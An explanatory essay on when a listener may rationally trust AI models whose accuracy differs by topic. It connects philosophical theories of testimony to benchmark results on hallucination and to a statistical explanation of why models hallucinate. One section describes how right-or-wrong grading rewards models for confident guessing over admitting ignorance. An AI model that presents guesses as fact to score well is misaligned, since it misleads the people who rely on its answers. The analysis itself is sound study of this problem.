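# Rational trust in AI sources whose reliability varies by topic

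## When does anyone have the right to believe what they are told?

AI models like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can be right almost every time on one topic and often wrong on another, yet write the same way about both. The question of rational trust is when a listener may reasonably believe such a source. A "listener" here is anyone who must decide whether to accept what a source says, including someone reading a screen.

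Suppose a listener asks a model for the date of the earthquake that destroyed Lisbon in the eighteenth century, and for the birth year of a surveyor who mapped a few Portuguese villages a century later and is named in only one parish history. The model answers in two equally confident sentences that the earthquake struck on 1 November 1755 and that the surveyor was born in 1821. The earthquake's date is correct and appears in thousands of books. The surveyor's birth year may also be correct, or it may only be a plausible year for a man of that period.

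A listener who knows neither fact sees no difference between the two replies. Human informants often give some sign of which topics they know less well. David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), counted it against witnesses when they spoke "with hesitation, or on the contrary, with too violent asseverations" (too much insistence). A local historian would probably pause over the surveyor, or say "I think". When a source's accuracy differs sharply between topics but its manner does not (uneven reliability), the listener loses that sign and has to look for something else. This loss matters in practice because people often grant conversational AI the authority and credibility of a human expert, as Álvarez and Espinosa (2024) observe in *The Value of Testimonial-Based Beliefs in the Face of AI-Generated Quasi-Testimony*.

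The even manner comes from how a language model, the type of AI model in question, produces text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing. The model predicts the next word or word fragment in passage after passage, and the training procedure slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers each time to improve the predictions. Further training on examples and ratings of good replies gives it the manner of a helpful assistant. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, adds one of the likelier ones to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. It can do this without looking up a record of the surveyor, although some products let the model search the web first and add the pages it finds to the text it continues. A topic is common for a model if the training text contains a lot about it, and rare, or in the "long tail", if the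 training text contains little or nothing about it. A great many passages put 1755 close to "Lisbon" and "earthquake", so their adjustments reinforce one another. Even when the surveyor is a rare topic, the model has learned from countless biographies what a birth year looks like in a sentence, so it can finish the sentence about him as smoothly as the one about the earthquake. A rare topic can still be well known locally, such as a dish that everyone in one valley cooks but hardly anyone has written about.

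### Testimony, justification and defeaters

Long before anyone built AI systems, philosophers were arguing about when to believe what one cannot check. They call this the problem of testimony. Testimony is telling someone something, in speech or writing, so that they may believe it on the teller's word. The term covers a stranger's directions and a chemistry textbook as well as statements made in court.

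Some philosophers have wanted a narrower definition of testimony. In a 1992 book, C. A. J. Coady required, among other things, that the speaker be competent to speak truly on the matter and that the statement be evidence for what it states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, critics answered with cases such as a man who announces that people spontaneously combust all the time. His listeners know he is hopeless on the subject, so his statement is no evidence, but he still seems to have testified. Jennifer Lackey defines testimony separately for the speaker and the listener. For the listener, an act of communication counts as testimony if the listener reasonably takes it to convey the information, whatever the speaker intended. A broad definition is safer for deciding when to believe, since a narrow one would rule out bad informants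 by definition without helping the listener spot them.

Justification makes a belief reasonable to hold, but it does not guarantee that the belief is true. Hume gives the example of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports he heard about the effects of frost. The reports were true, but Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly" because nothing in the prince's experience resembled what they described.

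A defeater is a reason for doubt that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. Peter Graham's *What's Wrong With Testimony?* describes two kinds. In the first example, someone says that Susan owns a dog, but the listener already knows that she does not, so the defeater counts directly against the claim. In the second, Phillip says that airlines have outlawed pets on planes, but the listener has good reason to think that Phillip does not know what he is talking about. This defeater undermines Phillip's word as evidence for the claim, without being evidence that the claim is false. A defeater can itself be defeated. If it turns out that Phillip has just read the new regulations, the doubt about him lapses. The standard term for a doubt that still stands after the listener has taken everything into account is "undefeated defeater".

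All the main theories agree that a listener who has an unanswered reason to doubt a claim should not believe it. They disagree about whether a listener may believe a claim when they have no reason for doubt and no particular reason for trust. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, gives the example of asking a stranger, about whom you know nothing, where she grew up and being told Spokane, Washington.

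### Reductionism

Reductionism is the view that a listener is justified in believing testimony only if they have positive reasons, not themselves resting on testimony, to think it reliable. It gets its name from the idea that this justification reduces to more familiar kinds. The listener hears a statement, remembers whether similar statements have turned out to be true, and infers that this one probably is too. Reductionists mainly want to avoid gullibility. If listeners needed no positive reasons, they could justifiably believe a random blogger as long as nothing about the blog looked wrong.

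Hume is the classic source for the view. He held that trust in witnesses comes only from having observed that people tend to tell the truth and that facts usually match reports. He thought belief should depend on the balance of observations. A hundred observations on one side and fifty on the other leave a doubtful expectation, while a hundred with a single exception give fairly strong assurance. He also thought that the strength of the evidence varies with how consistently that kind of report has matched that kind of fact.

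Global reductionism applies the demand to testimony as a whole. My friend says that he got a puppy; most of what people say is true; therefore he got a puppy. The listener needs grounds for the middle step, and those grounds may not come from anyone's say-so. Coady argued that nobody can get them. If I check what Alice told me by asking Bill, I need grounds for trusting Bill. Carly can vouch for Bill, but then somebody must vouch for Carly, and either the chain leads back to Alice or it never ends. I could escape by going to look for myself, which works well enough for puppies. To show that testimony in general is reliable, though, I would have to do the same for history, medicine and biology, and nobody has the time or the resources. (Critics add that testimony covers subjects too different from one another to have a single reliability.)

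Elizabeth Fricker, a leading modern reductionist, concedes much of this. In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker (1994) agrees that global reduction seems hopeless, and for a more basic reason than lack of time. Infants acquire a language and a picture of the world by simply trusting what others tell them. By the time they are old enough to check testimony, much of what they would check it with has come from testimony.

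Fricker replies that nobody needs the global result. Local reductionism requires only independent evidence that this speaker is trustworthy on this occasion. As a first approximation, she counts a speaker S as trustworthy about a claim P if, were S to assert P on this occasion, P would be true. To establish this, a listener normally needs facts about S herself, such as her character and circumstances. Those facts would not be needed if the condition were only "it is not the case that S asserts P and P is false". A listener who already knew P from some other source would know that this weaker condition held without knowing anything about S, and would not be learning P from S.

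The central argument of Fricker's opponents is that people do gain knowledge from testimony but generally cannot confirm independently that a given speaker is trustworthy, so they must have a right to trust without confirmation. Fricker accepts the first premise but rejects the second. She takes "trustworthy" to mean trustworthy here and now, which listeners can often confirm, for instance when they have checked many of the same person's statements and found them accurate. The evidence need not be elaborate. According to the summary on Fricker's Oxford web page, the listener needs some empirical evidence, "albeit of a broad non-specific kind", that the informant is trustworthy about her topic.

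The standard objection concerns young children. A three-year-old has not lived long enough to confirm much of what a parent says, and so lacks evidence of the parent's reliability, but three-year-olds plainly learn from their parents. It applies equally to global reductionism. In 1995 Fricker answered the objection by exempting children in the developmental phase and requiring such evidence only of adults. The exemption is sensible, but it implies that trust without evidence can justify belief at one age, so a reductionist needs to explain why it stops doing so.

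Adults also pose a problem for reductionism. Suppose a traveller in a new country asks a passer-by for directions and hears that the hotel is three blocks down the road. Most people would say that the traveller may believe this, even though the traveller knows almost nothing about the passer-by or about how honestly people in the area answer such questions. Tim Kenyon has defended local reductionism by pointing to the contextual information that even this traveller has. That information might include the fact that a passer-by rarely gains anything by misdirecting a tourist. The defence is fair, but the less evidence the reductionist requires, the less the view differs in practice from simply allowing the traveller to trust.

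Fricker's requirement that listeners monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness also faces an objection from psychology. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, argues from research on the detection of deception that monitoring does no better than blind trust. He concludes that Fricker is right that a reduction is needed, but that it isn't available. His conclusion is only moderately pessimistic, because there is evidence that people outside the laboratory discover lies by other methods. The research he draws on is about detecting lies, which is a separate matter from how well listeners detect honest mistakes.

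### Anti-reductionism

Anti-reductionism, also called non-reductionism, is the view that a listener may believe what they are told unless they have a reason for doubt. Fricker calls this the "presumptive right" thesis. On this view, "she told me so" is a complete defence of your belief that the stranger comes from Spokane. You don't also need the premise that most people speak the truth. A view that required this premise would be a form of reductionism, because the premise would be another piece of evidence for the listener to hold.

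Its historical source is Thomas Reid's *Inquiry* of 1764, reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*. Reid, a contemporary and critic of Hume, compared testimony with the senses. He thought that in both, the mind passes from a sign to a belief in the thing signified, partly because it is innately disposed to do so. Testimony relies on two matching dispositions. The "principle of veracity" is people's natural tendency to speak the truth, and Reid supposed that even the greatest liars speak truth a hundred times for each lie. The "principle of credulity" is people's natural tendency to believe what others tell them.

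Reid argued that credulity is natural, not learned. If trust came from reasoning and experience, it would grow with them, and the most experienced people would be the most trusting. Reid observed the reverse: children trust without limit until they meet with deceit, and experience then restrains them. He added that without this natural disposition, nobody would believe anything until they had examined it, most people could not find reasons for "the thousandth part" of what others tell them, and children could not learn at all. These are strong arguments that people must begin by trusting. They give less support to the claim that an adult with a lifetime of evidence may go on trusting without consulting it, and Reid himself said that adults use reason to learn to suspect testimony in some cases.

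Coady and Tyler Burge became two of the view's best-known defenders in the twentieth century. In 1993 Burge proposed the Acceptance Principle, under which a person is entitled to accept what someone presents as true if they can understand it and have no stronger reason not to. He thought this entitlement did not depend on any experience of how people behave. He argued that an intelligible assertion is, on the face of it, a sign that a rational being produced it, and that reason is a guide to truth.

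Graham accepts the principle but doubts that its basis is independent of experience. In his version, listeners have the presumptive right only if assertions are reliably true in normal conditions, though they don't need to know this or have evidence for it. Graham suggests why it might be true among humans: parents care about their children, people who work together need to share accurate information, people benefit from a reputation for honesty, and others pressure them to tell the truth. His anti-reductionism therefore relies on an empirical claim that Burge's does not, and the strength of the presumption depends on the conditions that keep speakers reliable.

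Critics charge that every version of the presumptive right licenses gullibility. Fricker calls it "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating", and thinks that any competent speaker knows too much about how assertions go wrong to want to form beliefs this way. Lackey gives an example that is harder to explain away. You see aliens drop a notebook written in what appears to be English, and you read in it that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no evidence about whether the aliens lie, joke or use words differently than we do. Since you have no defeater, the presumptive right seems to entitle you to believe the notebook, which strikes most people as absurd.

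An anti-reductionist can tighten the rule by requiring listeners to be on the lookout for defeaters, as Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson do. A listener who would have missed the warning signs then can't justify a belief by saying they saw none. This deals with the careless reader of blogs, but it helps less with the aliens, because even a vigilant reader of the notebook would find no warning signs. Burge's theory, as Graham explains it, openly allows that a listener who has ended up among reliably insincere or incompetent speakers, and has no reason to suspect it, is still entitled to believe them.

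### Hybrid views

Lackey's own theory, set out in 2008, places requirements on both listener and speaker. The listener needs some positive reasons that do not rest on testimony, but only enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational. The speaker must actually be reliable. Because the theory does not depend on the listener's reasons alone, they can be modest enough for the traveller to have them, and on Lackey's view young children can have them too. The reader of the alien notebook has no positive reasons at all, and so does not meet the listener's requirement.

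Requiring the speaker to be reliable creates another difficulty. Suppose that Rebecca, who is reliable, tells a driver that one motorway is jammed, and Umar, who is not, tells the same driver that another is clear. The driver has no reason to trust one more than the other. David Barnett used this case in 2015 against theories that make justification depend on the reliability of the processes behind a belief, and it applies equally to Lackey's theory. If the driver's modest reasons are good enough in both cases, only the belief about the jammed motorway is justified, even though the driver can see nothing that distinguishes the two reports. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opponents of reliability-based theories have argued that such a verdict is highly counterintuitive. A defender can say that the driver is blameless in believing both reports but justified in believing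 only Rebecca's. That may be correct, but the driver still cannot tell which report to believe.

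## How much less accurate are AI models on rare topics, and why?

The driver who hears from both Rebecca and Umar could learn over time to ignore Umar. A language model can be as good as Rebecca on earthquakes and as bad as Umar on surveyors, so its users can't separate the good answers from the bad by source. How much that matters depends on how much the model's accuracy differs between topics.

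In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues showed that models answered a question more accurately the more often the relevant facts appeared in the training text. Mallen and colleagues found a similar pattern that year with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 short questions. Later work has measured the gap in accuracy between common and rare topics in longer answers, which are closer to what people usually ask a chatbot for.

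### Rivers, disasters and cars

In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) introduced RiDiC, a dataset of 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. They ranked the items in each class by views of their English Wikipedia articles in 2024, then divided the ranking into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the views. Of the roughly 41,000 rivers with an English article, only 81 are in the head, including the Rio Grande and the Yangtze. The Medjerda River is in the torso, and the Pequonnock River is in the tail.

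Three models then wrote a description of every item. One was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, and the other two were much smaller, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. A program split each description into single claims, such as "Tropical Storm Edouard brought heavy rainfall", and searched Wikipedia for support for each one. The table gives the percentage of claims in English that the item's own article supported.

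| Model and subject | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rivers | 74 | 63 | 50 |
| GPT-5, disasters | 88 | 85 | 63 |
| GPT-5, cars | 77 | 72 | 63 |
| Llama, rivers | 58 | 42 | 25 |
| Llama, disasters | 72 | 70 | 43 |
| Llama, cars | 53 | 48 | 32 |

Qwen's scores were within five points of Llama's throughout. The larger model scored higher everywhere, and its scores fell proportionally less on obscure items, though the drop was still large.

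GPT-5 described obscure rivers in almost as much detail as famous ones. Its descriptions averaged 30 claims for rivers in the head and 27 for rivers in the tail. At the rates in the table, about 8 of the 30 claims lacked support, compared with about 14 of the 27.

A claim marked "unsupported" may still be true, because articles on obscure items are often short and any true claim they omit counts against the model. Braslavski and colleagues therefore ran the check again with extra evidence from Wikipedia's search function. Only the checker saw this evidence, so the second run tests the measurement, not whether search helps a model write better answers. GPT-5's score on tail rivers rose from 50% to 53%, partly because the checker found support elsewhere for some claims that had looked invented. Its score on head rivers fell from 74% to 66%. The articles on these famous rivers were already thorough,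 so the extra passages probably only hindered the checker, a small language model that reads only the five best-matching paragraphs.

With the extra evidence, GPT-5's accuracy gap between common and rare topics shrank from 24 points to 13 for rivers, from 25 to 14 for disasters and from 14 to 8 for cars. So accuracy does fall on rare topics, but the size of the drop depends heavily on how one checks the answers.

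Braslavski and colleagues also ran a cruder test that didn't use the checker. They compared the river lengths stated in the descriptions with those in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. GPT-5's root mean square error, which weights big mistakes heavily, was 51 km for head rivers and 99 km for tail rivers, even though the famous head rivers are generally longer and so leave more room for error. Llama's error rose from 84 km to 223 km. The reference figures aren't perfect either. Wikidata listed the Chicago River at 1.6 miles, and Wikipedia listed it at 156.

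The study probably understates the problem for very obscure topics. Everything in the dataset has a Wikipedia article, and the researchers left out very short articles because they would have had nothing to check the answers against. Even a river in RiDiC's tail, though obscure compared with the Yangtze, is better documented than the Portuguese surveyor, who has no Wikipedia article.

### Hard questions in 42 topics

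GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so its scores are weak evidence of how much current models know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that the researchers' company, Artificial Analysis, still runs on new models. The original version had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those it rated as answerable only by an expert. For example, one question was which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case.

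The instructions tell the model to be clear when it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Declining to answer or admitting ignorance is called abstention. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score adds one point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each incorrect answer and gives zero for partially correct or unattempted ones. It is scaled to run from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

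The test also reports a hallucination rate. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partial answers. Because the rate leaves out correct answers, a rate of 50% does not mean that half of the model's answers are false.

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Models have improved a lot since then. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the question set, which removed questions that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on the new set, with 58% of its answers correct and a hallucination rate of 11% (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new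 #1*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, with a hallucination rate of 50%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

Some of the most accurate models still guess often. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but had a hallucination rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

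Models also have different strengths. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and xAI's Grok 4 in health and science. Jackson and colleagues point out that a smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, came seventh in science but sixteenth overall, so an overall ranking can mislead someone who cares about one field.

The domain results are less useful for comparing one field with another. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* still colours each model's result by where it falls between the best and worst scores in that domain. This helps a lawyer choose a model, but good colours in law and health needn't mean equal accuracy in both. The six domains also aren't rare topics in themselves. Every field has facts that all textbooks repeat and facts that appear in a single judgment or manual, and the questions mostly test the more difficult ones.

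### The chance that a given answer is true

A listener can work out how likely an answer is to be true from the model's accuracy and hallucination rate together, but not from either alone.

Call the accuracy *a* and the hallucination rate *h*. The model answers a share *a* of all questions correctly. That leaves a share 1 − *a*, and the model gets a proportion *h* of those wrong, so wrong answers make up *h*(1 − *a*) of the total. Setting aside abstentions and partial answers, the chance that a given answer is true is the correct answers divided by the correct and wrong answers together:

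*a* / (*a* + *h*(1 − *a*))

For Gemini 4 Carbon, *a* is 0.58 and *h* is 0.11. Wrong answers make up 0.11 × 0.42, or about 4.6%, of the total, so Carbon gives a straight answer to about 62.6% of the questions. About 93% of those answers (0.58 / 0.626) are true.

Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy, *a*, follows from the other two figures. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so *a* − 0.5(1 − *a*) = 0.48, and *a* is about 0.65. The formula then gives 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.5 × 0.35), or about 79%.

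Opus therefore answers more questions correctly, but the answers Carbon gives are more likely to be right. Out of 100 questions, Opus gives about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones, and Carbon gives 58 right and 5 wrong. Someone who has to take the answers on trust should prefer Carbon, but someone who can easily check each one might still prefer Opus because it gives more right answers.

The overall score can hide this difference completely. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 46 on version 1.1. Fable got 68% of the questions right and, as its score implies, about 22% wrong, so about 76% of its answers were true. Argon got 48% right and about 2% wrong, so about 96% of its answers were true.

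Someone who believes the answers of a model with a low hallucination rate can still be wrong more often than right. Jackson and colleagues put Claude 4.5 Haiku among the more reliable models in the 2025 results because it guessed comparatively rarely, with a hallucination rate of only 26%. But its accuracy was 16%, so out of 100 questions it gave 16 right answers and about 22 wrong ones.

The formula also shows how a model can become unreliable on a rare topic without changing how it behaves. If a model had a hallucination rate of 50% on every topic and got 98% of questions right on a common topic, 99% of its answers there would be true. If it got only 20% right on a rare topic, a third of its answers there would be true. To keep 93% of its answers true on the rare topic, it would have to lower its hallucination rate to about 2%. Carbon's 93% is an average over 42 topics, so we can't assume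 it applies to the surveyor's birth year.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, version 1.1 consists of 3,000 private questions that models answer without any tools, including web search. The test therefore measures what a model can recall, which is another reason not to carry these figures over to everyday use. Many deployed assistants can search, and they should do better than these results suggest when they find a good page. One that finds the Arkansas judgment, for example, can read the county from it. Search won't help with the surveyor if the parish history has never been put online.

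Search also depends on what the model learned in training. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in context clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that hasn't learned the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. A model also has to identify when it needs to search, which is hard if it can't distinguish facts it learned from plausible guesses.

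### Why rare facts lead to false answers

Models learn less about topics with little training text, which explains why a model would lack an answer but not why it gives a false one. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala offered a mathematical explanation for the false answers in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), and developed it with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

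Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a pattern. Birthdays are an example, because every day of the year is still about equally likely even if you know a man's name, village and profession. By contrast, someone who has learned to add can work out a sum they have never seen.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 sentences that each give someone's birthday. Famous people appear many times, but 200 of the sentences are about people who appear only once. How likely is it that one more such sentence would be about someone who isn't in the first 1,000?

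The chance that the next sentence is about someone new is about 20%. If we remove one of the 1,000 sentences at random and treat it as the next one, there is a 20% chance that it is about a person who appears only once and is therefore missing from the other 999. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It uses the share of observations seen only once to estimate the chance that the next one is new.

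A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained further to be an assistant. If it imitates the training text well, about 20% of the birthdays it gives will also be for people whose birthdays it has never seen. Nothing in the training text distinguishes each of these people's true birthday from the 364 false ones, so the model will almost always pick a false one, and about 20% of the birthdays it gives will be wrong.

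People sometimes summarise this as the claim that a model can't learn a fact it has seen only once. The argument doesn't need that. Even a model that remembered all 200 of those birthdays perfectly would make the errors, because the errors come from the people it has never seen. (A real model may also fail to retain a fact it saw once, which would add to them.)

The 2025 paper turns this into an exact lower bound. With a probability of at least 99%, a base model's error rate is at least

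*s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

*N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the number of questions that the examples answer exactly once, divided by *N*. *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, *δ*, measures how badly the model matches the training text. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to its likelier responses and how often those responses occur.

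With a billion examples and *s* at 20%, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, which leaves a floor of about 19% minus *δ*. With only the example's 1,000 sentences, the third term is bigger than 2, so the bound guarantees nothing and the example only illustrates the reasoning. Kalai and colleagues also describe a learning method whose error rate comes close to *s*, so in their setting the floor can't be raised much. The 2024 theorem has a similar form but is about text that a model writes without being asked a question.

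The bound relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the training examples contain no mistakes and that the model faces the same mix of questions it was trained on. It also assumes that each question has one correct answer, which is equally likely to be any of the candidates and is unrelated to the answers to other questions. Real facts are seldom so arbitrary. For example, knowing that the surveyor drew maps in the mid-nineteenth century rules out most birth years, so a guess at his birth year is more likely to be right than a guess at his birthday.

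"I don't know" doesn't count as an error in this setting. A model that always responded this way would never be wrong, but it would have a large *δ*, because the training text usually does give an answer. So the theorem shows that a base model will hallucinate if it closely imitates text by people who mostly wrote about things they knew, not that AI systems must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that looked up answers in a database, and otherwise said it didn't know, would not hallucinate.

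This result is consistent with models being less accurate on rare topics. Thousands of books repeat the date of the Lisbon earthquake, and the 2024 paper finds no statistical reason for a model to get facts like that wrong. On a rare topic, most facts appear in the training text once or not at all. Testers can exploit the same weakness by asking about made-up concepts. Outsiders generally can't calculate *s* for a leading model, since its developer keeps the training text private.

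### Why later training leaves the errors in place

Developers train a base model further before releasing it, and could use this stage to teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of grading models discourages abstaining.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, it scores a quarter of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Guessing still scores higher on average when the chance is one in a thousand, so a model never gains by abstaining under this kind of grading.

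Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found only one that gave even partial credit for admitting ignorance. If developers use right-or-wrong marks as the reward in training, they directly reinforce whatever habits earn those marks, including lucky guessing. If they compare versions of a model by test scores, they will tend to keep the version that guesses. Artificial Analysis also says that this grading gives both models and the labs training them an incentive to attempt every question.

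AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so a guess with a one-in-four chance of being right loses half a point on average (0.25 − 0.75). Guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more likely than not to be right. Kalai and colleagues would go further by specifying in each question how confident a model should be before it answers.

How a model compares with others depends heavily on which score is used. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 50% right, five points below its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 13 below GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). But Argon's hallucination rate was 15%, against 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and their overall scores were almost the same, at 42 and 43. By the formula above, about 87% of Argon's answers were true, compared with about 77% of GPT-6 Astra's.

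This is good evidence that a developer can train away much of the guessing, but weaker evidence that grading causes it, because these models differ in many other ways. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without. The incentive argument is plausible even without such a test, and it would help explain why GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% when instructed to admit ignorance. Guessing that was rewarded throughout training may well continue despite one sentence of instructions. Further training can also make a model sound more confident in its wrong answers.

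### Language, reasoning and recency

Models also have weaknesses that have little to do with how obscure a topic is, such as lower accuracy in some languages. Braslavski and colleagues had the models describe the same kinds of items in Chinese, using only those with a Chinese Wikipedia article. On the best-known disasters, such as the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79, GPT-5 scored 88% in English and 45% in Chinese.

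Part of that drop comes from the measurement. When the researchers tested their Chinese checker on translated data, it scored 7.8 points below human judgments on average. Chinese Wikipedia also has less material to support a true claim. These problems probably don't explain all 43 points, but we can't tell from the study how much they do explain. A topic can also be common in one language and rare in another, so the effects of language and rarity are hard to separate. AA-Omniscience can't help with this because its questions are all in English and many of its sources come from English-speaking countries.

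Difficult reasoning is easier to separate from rarity, because a model can have all the facts it needs and still make a mistake in working out what follows from them. HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question test, has equal numbers of reasoning and knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions. The comparison is rough because the two halves contain different questions, but it suggests that how hard a question looks may be a poor guide to the risk of error. A model may be more likely to get the surveyor's birth year wrong than a long physics problem, even though the birth year is a very simple question.

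Models can also be wrong about recent events, because training text ends at some date and a model without search has no information about what happened afterwards. Even when the text includes a recent change, it may contain far more pages written before the change than after it. The model may then give an outdated answer, even on a topic that isn't rare. AA-Omniscience barely measures this problem, because fewer than 2% of its original questions concerned information that first became public in 2025, the year the benchmark came out.

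AI models can give outdated answers about voting because deadlines, polling places and identification rules can change from one election to the next, while pages about the old arrangements stay online. Rarity can add to the problem, since few pages cover the arrangements in any one county. But few voters would think of an election as an obscure topic, so someone who distrusted AI only on obscure topics would have no reason to doubt an outdated answer.

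## Do the theories of testimony license belief in an unevenly reliable source?

A listener may know that a model is less reliable on rare topics and still have to decide whether to believe its next answer. Theories of testimony are meant to settle such decisions, but philosophers developed them for human speakers, and many deny that a machine can testify.

### Is AI output testimony?

When a neighbour says that the main road is closed, she normally believes it and wants you to believe it, and you can blame her if she made it up. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, finds that mainstream work on testimony similarly assumes that a testifier must have intentions, be answerable to norms, and be the kind of thing one can trust. On the usual view, an AI model meets none of these conditions.

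*Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) quotes an early version of the argument, which Bernard Williams made in 1973. Williams wrote that a machine's inner state leads directly to what it prints. In his view, if something interrupts that connection, the machine has broken down rather than lied, because it cannot decide to say something other than what it believes. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated station announcements "fake testimony", and a talk abstract from the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics and Epistemology Group* (2023) applies the same label to ChatGPT.

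In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) base their argument on responsibility. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they argue that to assert something is to commit oneself to defending it, and nobody can hold a machine to a commitment. Brandom's example is a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as they could from a light sensor, but the parrot hasn't claimed anything, and only the listener is responsible for the inference. Now suppose the parrot also squawks the names of colours it has rarely met, such as mauve, more or less at random. Its "red" is still good evidence, but anyone who relies on the parrot needs to know which words it learned properly.

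Almotahari (2025) suggests in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that even a perfectly reliable machine might not count as a testifier. Cooperative speakers consider what their listener wants to find out and try to answer correctly. Almotahari calls this attitude discursive respect, and argues that we owe it to anyone who shows it to us. Since we don't owe it to present language models, they must lack it, and so they can't assert anything. They may be more like clocks, which indicate the time but don't assert it.

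The other side replies that human testimony often lacks the same features. Jennifer Lackey describes a creationist teacher whose pupils learn about evolution from her although she doesn't believe in it. Lackey thinks only persons testify, but Billy Wheeler asks why a machine can't testify if testifiers needn't believe what they say. Christopher Green argues that beliefs formed from a machine's words can have the same content and status as beliefs formed from a person's, use the same abilities and feel the same to the listener, so a separate category adds nothing. Machines can arguably even be insincere, through their designers. Freiman and Miller mention the recorded message "your call is third in line", whose designers may have chosen the number to keep callers from hanging up.

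Freiman and Miller take a middle position. They call a machine's linguistic output quasi-testimony if its designers built the machine to produce output that strikes people as sufficiently like testimony. The output must also conform to an epistemic norm (a standard for knowledge or justified belief) that derives from, or closely resembles, the norm for human testimony in the same setting. An automated gate announcement qualifies because it sounds like an employee's and passengers can expect the same accuracy from it. They can then have "quasi-trust" in it, which rests on what they are entitled to expect of an announcement, not just on how accurate past ones were.

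This definition suits devices with a narrow job. In 2020 Freiman and Miller wrote that machine assertions, unlike human ones, were scripted and confined to planned contexts, and they accepted that the notion of quasi-testimony would need rethinking if that changed. It has changed with chatbots. Nobody has checked what a chatbot will say about Portuguese surveyors, whereas an airport can check every sentence its loudspeaker will produce. If conforming to the norm means that the particular answer meets the standard, then the model's answer about the Lisbon earthquake is quasi-testimony and its answer about the surveyor may not be, although they look alike. If it means only that the designers aimed at the standard, both answers qualify, but the label doesn't show how often the designers succeeded on each kind of topic.

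Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, keeps the human-centred definition of testimony. Bell accepts that present AI systems probably don't testify, but proposes reasoning about them as if they did, much as scientists use one system as a model of another. Many people already talk to chatbots as if they testified. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, observes that people argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive. But the analogy is only useful where AI systems and human informants are alike, and they differ in an important way here, because a human informant would probably hesitate over the surveyor.

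The dispute may have no single resolution. In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili argues that people disagree partly because they have different conceptions of what asserting requires, and that machine utterances satisfy some of these conceptions better than others.

It matters little to a reductionist whether AI output counts as testimony. Reductionists want independent evidence that a neighbour is reliable, just as they would for a thermometer. Cummins (2026), in *Can Machines Testify?*, warns that if AI output can't be testimony, we can't justify beliefs based on it with the tools that theories of testimony offer. That is true of the anti-reductionist's presumption in favour of testimony, but the reductionist's tools are observation, memory and inference, which work on any source.

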